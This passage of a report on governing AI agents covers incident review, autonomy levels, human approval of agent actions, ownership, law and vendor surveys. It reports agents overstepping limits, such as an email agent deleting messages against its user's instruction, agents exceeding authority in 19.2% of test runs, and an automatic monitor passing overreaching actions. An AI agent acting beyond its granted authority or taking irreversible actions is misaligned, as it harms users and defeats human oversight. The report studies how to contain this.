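| Deployer | Has many of the records, knows its own rules and can start at once | May have caused the harm by giving the agent too much access |
| Vendor | Understands the agent and may be able to rerun it | May see only part of the trail, and pays less if the deployer takes the blame |
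| Outside forensics firm | Had no part in the incident | Usually works for one side, which decides what it can examine |
| Regulator | Can demand evidence and impose consequences | Cannot examine every incident closely, and does not divide the bill between companies |

The deployer has to do the first review, because it must stop the leak and may have only 72 hours to report it. It should save the logs and the agent's settings before changing anything, since a hurried repair may make it impossible to rerun the agent as it was. But the deployer should not be the final judge of its own conduct, because its staff may look closely at the agent's last message and never ask who connected the agent to the full customer table.

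A vendor has the opposite temptation, to point out truthfully that the deployer chose the permissions while saying little about a weakness it had seen with other customers. But its help is hard to replace when only the vendor can run the right version of the agent. The best arrangement is for the vendor to do the reruns while someone independent chooses which actions to remove and watches the results.

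An outside forensics firm is the natural choice for that role when the losses are large or the companies disagree. At WorkOS, such a firm helped confirm whose agent had copied the records, which was a matter of matching evidence and had a fairly clear answer. Dividing responsibility also requires judging what each party should have done, so the firm's independence matters more. The deployer and vendor could appoint the firm jointly, give it both sets of logs and agree in advance which duties it will apply.

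Only the regulator can compel a reluctant company to answer, so it is the most important reviewer for a customer who has no contract with the vendor and no access to the logs. But the regulator usually depends on evidence that others collected, so when a deployer sends it a polished report, it should ask for the underlying trail and test a few of the conclusions itself.

Any of these reviewers can use software to search a long trail. CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens, or pieces of text, to review each LongRCA log, which costs much less than half an hour of an expert's time. But it identified the exact step in only about a quarter of long logs, so its answer is useful for deciding where to start reading. A company that disciplined an employee or refused a customer's claim based on that answer alone would be wrong too often.

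## Who decides how much autonomy an agent gets

A reviewer who traces a leak back far enough usually finds a decision that somebody made before the agent started work, such as connecting it to the full customer table, though often nobody remembers making it. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that organisations decide implicitly what agents may do, through the access they grant at installation, and cannot check later whether that access is still appropriate. An explicit decision would at least leave a record of who made it and why. It has to cover both what the agent can access and its autonomy level, which is how far it may act before it must ask or tell a person.

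### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | In the email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The employee writes the email and asks the agent for an order number |
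| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take over | The agent drafts, and the employee rewrites what she likes |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The agent asks whether to offer a refund, then finishes the email |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or needs a sign-off | The agent writes the email and asks for a yes or no |
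| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch it or switch it off | The employee finds the email in the log after it has gone |

Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits high-stakes expert work, and the approver level suits jobs with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They doubt the observer level is worth its risks in most cases. The exceptions they give are closed test environments and tasks so complex that human involvement would add errors.

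*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the scale unchanged. The "user" in this scale can be another agent, which matters when a company uses the scale to assign responsibility. A vendor could truthfully describe an agent as working at the approver level when the approver is also software.

### Autonomy, capability and access

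Developers can decide how much autonomy an agent gets separately from how capable it is. They can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only operate a calculator may run unsupervised without endangering anyone's records, while an agent with dozens of tools may consult its user at every step. IMDA makes the same distinction, and calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space".

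Low autonomy does not make up for broad access, though companies are tempted to rely on it. An agent that can read every customer's record but needs approval to send an email can still leak data in other ways. The agent in the email case also queried an outside service, and a query can carry customer details out of the company just as an email can. An agent without access to a record cannot leak it by any route, including those that nobody thought to put behind approval.

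An agent may also act with more autonomy than its user allowed. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes what happened in February to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She connected OpenClaw to her email account and told it to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she agreed. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone.

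SmarterArticles also reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so it does not predict how often a given company's agent would do this, but it is far too high for anyone to treat a written instruction as a limit. IMDA advises companies to enforce approvals through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. Yue's agent could not have deleted anything if its account had lacked permission to delete.

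### What people do when an agent asks

Every level below observer relies on a person paying attention at the right moment. The best figures on whether people do this come from Anthropic and cover a very large number of approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but they suggest that people engage more readily with a proposal they have a view on than with a technical command in the middle of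 a job.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall. They stopped about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a program that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

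Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it stood to benefit if human reviewers did badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. The fall over a session is uncertain too, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Still, the results would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for routine approval to look like a dependable safeguard.

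People catch more threats when they are looking for them, but they still miss many. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested. The average player missed one threat in three. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat without also blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands. Threats are much rarer in real use than in the game, which makes it harder to stay alert for them.

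#### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to stop checking each step and watch for signs of trouble. Some of the difference may be due to selection. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users had run roughly 750 sessions, and people who distrusted the agent would have given up long before that.

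Watching an agent and interrupting it works fairly well for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but badly for email, because the message has gone by the time anyone interrupts. The study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, but at that rate, a company whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would have 80 a day that it could not undo.

### When an approval adds accountability

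In the email case, the log shows that the sales manager approved draft B. The approval helps the customer only if the manager had a real chance to stop the message. The approval screen must have shown the full text and the recipient. The manager must have known enough to recognise the problem, had time to read the draft, and been free to refuse without being blamed for the delay. If so, the manager made a decision and can explain it. Otherwise, the approval mainly gives the company somebody to blame, and the manager becomes the moral crumple zone.

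Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think most products create the second situation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users, telling them to "review" and "double-check" but giving them virtually no tools for doing so. They add that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight needs. They offer a position paper, not an experiment, but the approval figures are consistent with their argument. Cursor, which built the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, has reached a similar view of its own prompts. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

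IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Very few rejections and very fast responses can each be a sign of rubber-stamping or of a good agent, so a company needs a further test. It could use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a fake draft that plainly should not go out, in a system that cannot send it. An approver who misses most of the fakes is not a safeguard. The company should respond by changing the agent's access or the approver's workload, since Anthropic's results suggest that most people would fail in the same conditions.

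An approval also needs a clear scope. When Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had already approved. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Human colleagues make the same mistake when they treat a manager's approval of one email about a customer as approval of the follow-up.

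On these figures, replacing tired approvers with software would stop more harmful actions, but no person would see the message before it was sent. Whoever chose automatic review for that kind of message then has to answer for the choice, and the company should record who made it. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Making the decision

A company deciding how much autonomy to give an agent should consider four things about each type of action, because the same agent may do both harmless and dangerous work.

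- Sensitivity: how much harm could the data do in the wrong hands, or if it were wrong or missing?
- Reversibility: can the company undo the action, including its effects on other people?
- Reach: how many records, systems and outsiders could one mistake affect?
- Detection: how likely is somebody to notice a mistake, and how soon?

IMDA's longer list also includes the complexity of the task, the agent's exposure to untrusted outside content and how much of a vendor's agent the deployer can see. In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation, set rules for its agent's autonomy by scoring every kind of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It does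 not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos puts access requests in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible. A company can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but it can't make somebody forget what they read in the meantime. Disclosure is nearly always irreversible, so an agent that can reveal sensitive data rarely belongs in the lowest tier.

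Vendors' defaults have a similar gap. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, needs approval to change a file but not to read one. Anthropic's auto mode also allows file reads without review, although it has a rule against searching for credentials. These defaults are based on what an action changes, which makes sense for source code. A company that uses such an agent on medical records also needs to account for the information an action could reveal.

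#### What the decision should produce

The result should be a short signed document that somebody can turn into settings. It lists the records and tools the agent can use, the actions that need approval, limits on volume or value, the signatories, and an expiry date. If an approver is unavailable, or the agent attempts something the document does not cover, the action should be refused, as IMDA also advises.

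Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's collection, comes close to this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may process, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent receives only reference codes, never names or bank details. The authority covers a single payroll cycle, so the director has to decide again the following month. This is Terminal 3's account of its own product, but the design shows that an expiry date can be built into the permission instead of depending on someone to remember it.

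Some events should prompt an early review of an agent's autonomy. IMDA lists changes of model or tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements. An incident, or the departure of whoever answers for the agent, should also prompt a review. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate lapse whenever the agent's tools or environment change. They suggest testing an agent by finding the least help it needs to complete its tasks. That would be a poor basis for granting autonomy over sensitive data unless the test also counted leaks, because an agent can complete a task and still disclose sensitive data in the process.

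Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, as it demonstrates reliability, rather than assuming it is ready. Singapore's government technology agency did something similar with coding agents. It first gave them to its own staff, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools, and is now extending them to other agencies. A company that does this should make it as easy to move an agent back a stage as to move it forward, because an agent's good record with one model is weaker evidence of how reliable it will be with the next.

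### A decision for the email agent

Applied to the customer-email agent, the procedure gives different answers for reading, drafting and sending.

| Action | Main risk | Level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Exposure of records the task does not need | Observer | The database releases only the record of the customer who wrote in, and only the fields needed for a reply |
| Drafting | Details that should not be in the message | Collaborator | The draft stays inside the company, and the employee can edit or discard it |
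| Sending | A disclosure that nobody can reverse | Approver | The mail server refuses any message without an approval tied to its exact text and recipient |

The agent gets the highest level of autonomy for reading data because its permissions provide most of the protection. A person could not usefully approve hundreds of database queries a day, and there is little to approve when the agent can open only one record. The same agent should not have this much autonomy if it can access the full table.

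Drafting requires judgement about what the recipient should know. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies in which an agent filling in social assistance applications often included irrelevant personal details. Sometimes it treated everything it had been given as required. An employee who knows the customer can spot such details, and at the collaborator level she can correct the draft herself instead of describing the problem to the agent.

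The number of messages an agent may send should depend on how much time the approver has to read them. Suppose an employee can spend two hours a day on approvals and needs two minutes to read each message properly. The agent may then send up to 60 messages a day. Without that cap, it could produce several hundred, and the employee would have to skim them.

The sales manager signs as the agent's owner, the manager in charge of customer records approves the fields, and the security team approves the credentials and the log. The permission lasts three months. At the review, the company might find that 45 of the 60 daily messages are standard replies containing no customer details. It could let the agent send those without approval, using fixed templates, while someone checks a sample. The employee could then cover 240 messages a day in the same two hours, because only a quarter would need her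 approval.

### Who is best placed to decide

Several people and organizations could claim the right to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. They differ in what they know, what they want and how much of the harm they would bear if the agent mishandled sensitive data.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Exposure to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | Knows the task, but little about the agent's access | Saves time by approving | May be blamed, but seldom loses data |
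| Business team | Knows the work and the customers | Gains directly from faster work | Loses customers after a leak |
| Security team | Knows the keys, logs and likely attacks | Gets little credit for a useful agent, so may refuse too often | Has to handle the incident |
| Data owner: the manager in charge of a set of records | Knows what the records contain | Gains little from the agent | Must explain any loss of records |
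| Board | Knows the company's finances and appetite for risk, but few details | Wants growth without scandal | Faces fines and claims on the company |
| Vendor, through default settings | Knows how the agent behaves across many customers, but not these records | Sells more if agents work without interruption | Often limited by contract |
| Regulator | Knows the law and some incidents elsewhere | Gains nothing from the agent | None directly |

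Data subjects have the most to lose, but they do not appear in the table because companies hardly ever consult them. Personal assistants are different because the user is often also the data subject. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people which data they would let such an assistant share and found that their preferences differed, which is a good reason to let each user decide. An employee handling other people's records does not have the same claim to decide by personal preference.

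Vendors have more influence than their place in the table might suggest, because many customers never change a default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, except where users or administrators had already chosen a setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Enterprise administrators were to get an email first. Anthropic's data suggest that the change made users safer on average, and the company has seen far more sessions than any customer could. But a small firm on a Team plan that had never considered how much autonomy to allow got a new level on a date its supplier chose. The firm remains the controller of the data its agent handles, so it should set the level itself, even if it picks the vendor's default.

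The business team should propose how much autonomy an agent gets, since it understands the work, but it has too much to gain to decide alone. The data owner should be able to refuse access to the records, and the security team should be able to refuse the credentials. A board cannot examine each agent, but it can set a limit for all of them, such as barring any agent from sending health data outside the company without a person's approval. IMDA likewise expects senior leaders to define the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Individual users should be free to choose less autonomy than the company allows, but not more.

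### The case for a single named owner

When so many people sign, each can assume that another is watching. A named owner gives regulators and customers one person to question, and the expiry notice can go to that person. According to IMDA, a "use case owner" at PwC Singapore remains accountable for a report-writing agent and for making sure that people oversee it. Risk specialists advise, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and the staff who use it review its drafts.

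One objection to naming a single owner is that no one person knows enough. The sales manager can't judge whether a mail credential is secure, and the security team can't judge what a customer would mind. Another is that the role may become a formality, with one manager listed as the owner of hundreds of agents and reviewing none of them. Naming an owner also does no more than decide in advance whom to blame if that person is too junior to refuse a project that a director wants.

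These objections are mostly about limits on what the owner can do, which a company can fix. The owner needs the power to switch the agent off and reduce its access without asking permission, and enough time to review the results. The data owner and security team should still answer for the parts they signed. Ownership should be tied to a job as well as a named person, and the agent's credentials should stop working if that job becomes vacant. If a company can't find willing owners for all its agents, it probably has too many.

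The owner answers first inside the company, but this does not make the owner personally liable for a leak, because the company is still the controller.

### The limits that the law sets

#### Automated decisions in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

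Most customer emails don't involve decisions of that kind. But if the agent also rejected insurance claims or closed accounts, Article 22 could apply, and the company could not avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on everything. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it to decide whether to grant a contract. A company whose staff accept 97% of an agent's recommendations would need good evidence that they had really considered them.

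The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, these rules have let companies make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, though tighter restrictions remain for health data and other especially sensitive categories. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement in the UK either.

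Both laws protect people from certain decisions, but neither gives the customer in the email case a say in how freely the agent handles her records. She therefore has to rely on the GDPR's general duties of security and data minimisation.

#### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

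Article 14 would be hard for an agent at Feng and colleagues' observer level to meet, because its user can switch it off but cannot change what it does. Assigning a junior employee to oversee the agent without allowing them to reject its actions would breach Article 26. These duties take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, the same postponed dates as the logging rules. Like those rules, they would not usually apply to an agent that only writes to customers.

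#### Singapore's framework

Singapore's IMDA has a voluntary framework specifically for agents. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and equip users to meet their own responsibilities.

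The framework is more specific about autonomy than the European laws are. It recommends approval for editing sensitive data and for irreversible actions, which expressly include sending communications. It also recommends that companies check whether their approvers are still paying attention. A person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. In Elsayed and Jones's healthcare example, this limit would stop the colleague without clearance from getting patient records through somebody else's agent, provided the agent ran with the asker's permissions and not its creator's.

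The framework's evidence is weak because the companies in its case studies described their own systems, and few reported failures. A company can also ignore the advice without penalty, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If a company's agent emailed confidential records without approval, a claimant could cite the framework as a published account of what a careful company would have done.

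## What surveys show about barriers inside organisations

A company that followed Singapore's framework would know which agents it runs, who answers for each one and what each one has done. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many companies lack this information. Companies that sell security software, AI products or consulting paid for nearly all of these surveys, and for most questions respondents were judging their own employer. The results are still useful, especially where surveys with different sponsors found the same problem.

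### Unclear ownership

The Cloud Security Alliance, a security non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 28% of respondents said the security team mainly decides how agents log in and what they can access, 21% said developers and 19% said IT, while 9% said there was no clear owner.

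Baron concludes that "no single team" owns agents' access, but the results would look much the same if every company had one clear owner and different companies chose different teams. Better evidence of a gap comes from the 9% without a clear owner and the 15% who, in answer to another question, did not know who would be responsible if an agent did something unintended.

1Password, which sells password and access software, asked about accountability more directly. In May and June 2026 it surveyed 1,000 employees of American companies with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers. It asked them who was "ultimately held accountable" for agents' actions in practice and, separately, who should be. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 65% gave different answers to the two questions.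 Atwell does not say which way these respondents would shift accountability, so they could think that companies blame ordinary employees too much or too little.

Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK in August 2025, according to HR Dive. Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* reports that 39% said nobody was responsible when an agent failed, or did not know who was. The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* gives 33%, and Carey's (2025) *Why Workers Still Hesitate To Embrace Their AI Colleagues* gives a third. The higher figure probably covers only the 1,021 British respondents, since Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'* attributes results from the same set to British employees. If so, the American figure would be about 27%.

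| Who answers for an agent's actions or mistakes | IT and security professionals (Baron) | IT, security and development staff (Atwell) | Office workers (The AI Economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or IT team | 28% | 13% (security only) | 20% (IT only) |
| Developers or the agent's creator | 25% | – | 9% |
| Business owners or managers | 18% | 41% | – |
| Person using the agent | 6% | 19% | 22% |
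| The agent itself | – | 5% | – |
| Nobody, or don't know | 15% (don't know) | – | 33% |

A dash means the published results give no figure. The questions differed, so only large differences mean much. IT and security professionals seldom named the agent's user, but office workers, who are often the users themselves, named the user more than anyone else. Two groups in one company could easily hold these different beliefs until data leaked.

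The 33% figure for office workers combines people who think nobody is responsible with people who don't know. Some of those who don't know may work for companies that have chosen an owner but haven't told staff, which is much easier to fix than having no owner.

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations in February 2026. Of these, 44.7% said their security team handled agent risk from day to day, 34.7% said several teams shared it, and one respondent (0.3%) said a business unit owned it. The survey did not include business managers, who might have answered differently.

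Security teams may also lack the authority to refuse an agent. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 662 security chiefs, 64% of whom reported to IT leadership. If the IT department wants an agent, these security chiefs have to object to their own superiors.

### Tracing what an agent did

In August 2025 the Harris Poll surveyed 812 senior data executives in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells an AI platform. They worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. According to Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report*, 95% said they could not fully trace AI decisions if a regulator asked for the reasoning. Some press reports attribute this answer to chief data officers, but the sample also included vice-presidents and directors.

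The 95% would include both an executive who could trace all but a few decisions and one who could trace none. Executives would also find it harder to answer yes because the question covers the reasoning. In the email case, the data chief of a company with a complete log might still truthfully answer no.

Companies do seem to hold back AI when they cannot explain its decisions. Dataiku (2025) found that 52% of respondents had delayed or blocked an agent because they could not explain its decisions well enough, although only 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approval. In a later Harris Poll of chief information officers, published by Dataiku (2026) in February, 85% said gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects.

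Arkose Labs asked the 300 leaders it surveyed whether they could definitively prove that an agent had caused a security or fraud incident, and 26% were very confident that they could. Definitive proof is a demanding standard, and proving whose agent it was would be even harder, as WorkOS discovered.

The results of Baron's survey can look alarming or reassuring depending on how the question was worded. Only 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. But 69% of them agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

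The survey also suggests why tracing is difficult. Respondents could choose several answers about how their agents log in. 43% said agents used shared accounts, which don't show which agent acted, and 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity. Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones added that a company's agent may deal with another company's agent, which then connects to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. They wanted maps of these connections to see which other systems a failing agent might affect.

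Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling and recording access to data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) reports that 17% could produce a complete AI audit trail within an hour and 27% within one business day, while half could not do so within a day. These figures fit together best if the 27% excludes the 17%, so that 44% in total could produce the trail within a day. A company that needed two days could still meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach.

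In another survey for a vendor, Strata Identity, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access. This figure measures confidence, since the respondents had not necessarily faced such an audit.

### Knowing which agents exist and what they can reach

Okta, which sells identity software, used the same research firm for two surveys and got very different results. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of 292 executives surveyed in March 2026 were confident in their organisation's visibility into the AI tools people used. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 47% of 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives surveyed in June were confident that they could identify all the agents in their systems.

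The March and June results probably differ because the surveys asked different questions of different people, not because companies lost sight of their agents in three months. The March question was about AI tools in general, and 91% of the executives led or oversaw teams responsible for AI, so many were assessing their own work. The June question was about every agent, and it went to people whose job is to look for gaps and who may need to justify a larger budget.

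Of the 492 office workers in Okta's March survey, 52% had used an AI tool for work without approval. Okta treats this as evidence that the executives were overconfident. It may be, but the workers and executives did not necessarily come from the same companies. The 52% also includes anyone who had ever used an unapproved tool, even if only once to shorten a memo.

In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study blamed tools that let employees without technical training build agents faster than anyone can register them. Nearly all thought a company had to begin with an inventory of each agent's owner, location and status. They also wanted a card for each agent listing the tools it connects to, its autonomy level, and evidence that it has only the access its task requires.

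Three surveys measured different things, but each suggests that agents' access is too broad. Atwell reports that agents had accessed unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that 40% of developers left agents with access after a task had ended. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often received more access than they needed, though only 21% agreed strongly. Kiteworks found that just 26% used technical controls to restrict agents to their authorised tasks and data.

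Another 1Password finding is less certain. Atwell writes that agents access roughly twice as much data as they have approval for. This compares types of data, such as HR records and regulated data, so it doesn't show that agents read twice as many records. No one inspected the agents' logs either, and a developer who knows of one agent that reached an HR file could reasonably report that agents at the company access HR data.

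### How closely people supervise agents

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Only 21% said that their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Some companies probably had no agents to govern yet, since 74% planned to deploy them within two years. But Deloitte describes its sample as organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so ordinary companies may be further behind.

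KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 63% of companies required human validation of agents' outputs in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a year earlier. The share of organisations actively deploying agents also rose, from 12% in 2024 to 54%. Companies without agents have little reason to require such checks, so some of the increase in required validation may reflect wider use of agents rather than stricter supervision. The article gives no sample size. It also does not define validation, so the 63% may include the kind of routine approval that did badly in Anthropic's experiment.

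Other surveys found lower rates when they asked about particular checks. In Baron's survey, 53% required human approval or review for high-impact or sensitive actions. Kiteworks found that 30% required human review before an AI system accessed high-risk data. People may check what an agent produces more often than what it reads. If so, they would miss any customer details that left the company in a query.

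Most companies do not give agents full autonomy. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on unknown agents, 13% reported doing so, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier ones. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025 for Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Fortune (2025) reports that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own.

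Companies also need to be able to stop an agent quickly. Of the security chiefs Okta surveyed, 55% said they could revoke an agent's access within hours of a breach, and 26% said they could do so within minutes. Either response time would limit a slow leak, but not a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

### What workers and executives see differently

Salesforce, which sells AI agents, worked with YouGov in September 2025 to survey 1,515 office workers in Australia and 617 in New Zealand. Of these 2,132 workers, 38% were concerned about a lack of accountability for AI mistakes. Salesforce calls this their top concern, but its own article reports higher figures for data privacy (46%) and trust in the outputs (40%).

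Lack of accountability worried 59% of non-managers but only 29% of managers. Junior staff seldom choose the agents they work with, so they may fear being blamed for someone else's decision. Managers may also know more about who would answer for a mistake. In either case, a company that asked only its managers would underestimate how worried its staff are.

Executives and workers also disagree about company rules. In Okta's March survey, 65% of executives thought their AI policies were very clear, compared with 43% of office workers. 1Password (2025) found a similar divide in an earlier survey of 5,200 office workers in six countries. Help Net Security's *Employees keep finding new ways around company access controls* reports that few security teams in that survey thought their company lacked an AI policy, while far more employees had never seen one. A company would struggle to justify blaming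 an employee for breaking a policy the employee had never seen.

In Dataiku's survey, 56% of data executives said that chief information and data officers were the most likely to take the blame for losses from failed AI, while 46% said these officers were the most likely to get credit for gains.

### Skills, cost and the law

Deloitte's respondents named insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to using AI in existing work. In Asana's survey, 82% of respondents called proper training essential for using agents, but only 38% of employers had provided it, according to HR Dive. In a survey of workers by BCG (2025), only a third understood how agents function. These surveys cover AI at work in general, but the skills shortage also affects data protection, because an employee who does not know that an agent can query the whole customer table has little reason to ask why it did.

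Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) found that 33% of the organisations Asana considers successful at expanding AI had clear agreements on how to divide tasks between people and AI, compared with 13% of the others. The agreements may have helped, or better-run companies may be more likely both to expand AI successfully and to write such agreements down.

Limited budgets and staff are also a barrier, cited by 39% of security chiefs in Okta's June survey, behind poor visibility into AI identities (48%) and ahead of divisions between AI and security teams (33%). Arkose Labs found that organisations spent an average of about 6% of their security budgets on agent risk. That share seems low to Arkose, which sells protection against this risk, but whether it is too low depends on how much of an organisation's risk comes from agents.

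In Baron, 23% of respondents said it takes one to three days to set up and maintain a typical agent's login and credentials, 20% said four to ten days, and 32% did not know. At two days per agent, a company with 1,000 agents would need 2,000 working days, or about nine people working for a year. That workload could lead a team to give a new agent an existing shared account. Okta also surveyed 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026, and 57% described the effort of securing their agents, apps and workflows as high.

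The surveys contain little evidence about legal uncertainty. Okta reports that 65% of Canadian security chiefs saw the lack of an industry standard as a barrier, but that is about 17 of 26 people. In KPMG's survey, 91% of leaders expected data security, privacy and risk to influence their AI strategy over the following six months, but they could expect this even if they knew exactly what the law requires.

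Surveys would be more useful if they asked companies whether they had cancelled or delayed an agent because they could not tell who would be liable for its mistakes. National statistics offices are well placed to ask, since they can sample businesses at random and have no product to sell.

### How much weight the figures can bear

Surveys sponsored by Aembit, 1Password, Okta and Kiteworks all found that companies control agents' access badly, and all four sponsors sell ways to control access. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from sponsors with opposing interests. Even without inventing figures, a sponsor can produce a misleading survey by choosing a topic where its product would help, setting a high standard in the question, and counting everyone who falls short of the top answer as a problem.

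The samples have weaknesses too. Arkose Labs claims a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, which is about right for 300 people chosen at random, but the company doesn't describe its sample as random. The margin also excludes any bias from who agreed to take part. National comparisons can depend on very few people. Okta found that only 12% of American security chiefs felt fully aligned with their board on AI risk, which is about five respondents.

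The descriptions of figures also change as people repeat them. Baron's 68% covers everyone who could not "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. The Cloud Security Alliance's own press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), dropped the word "very". By November, Stojan was writing that 68% could not "reliably" tell the two apart, although he warned readers to treat such vendor-sponsored findings with caution.

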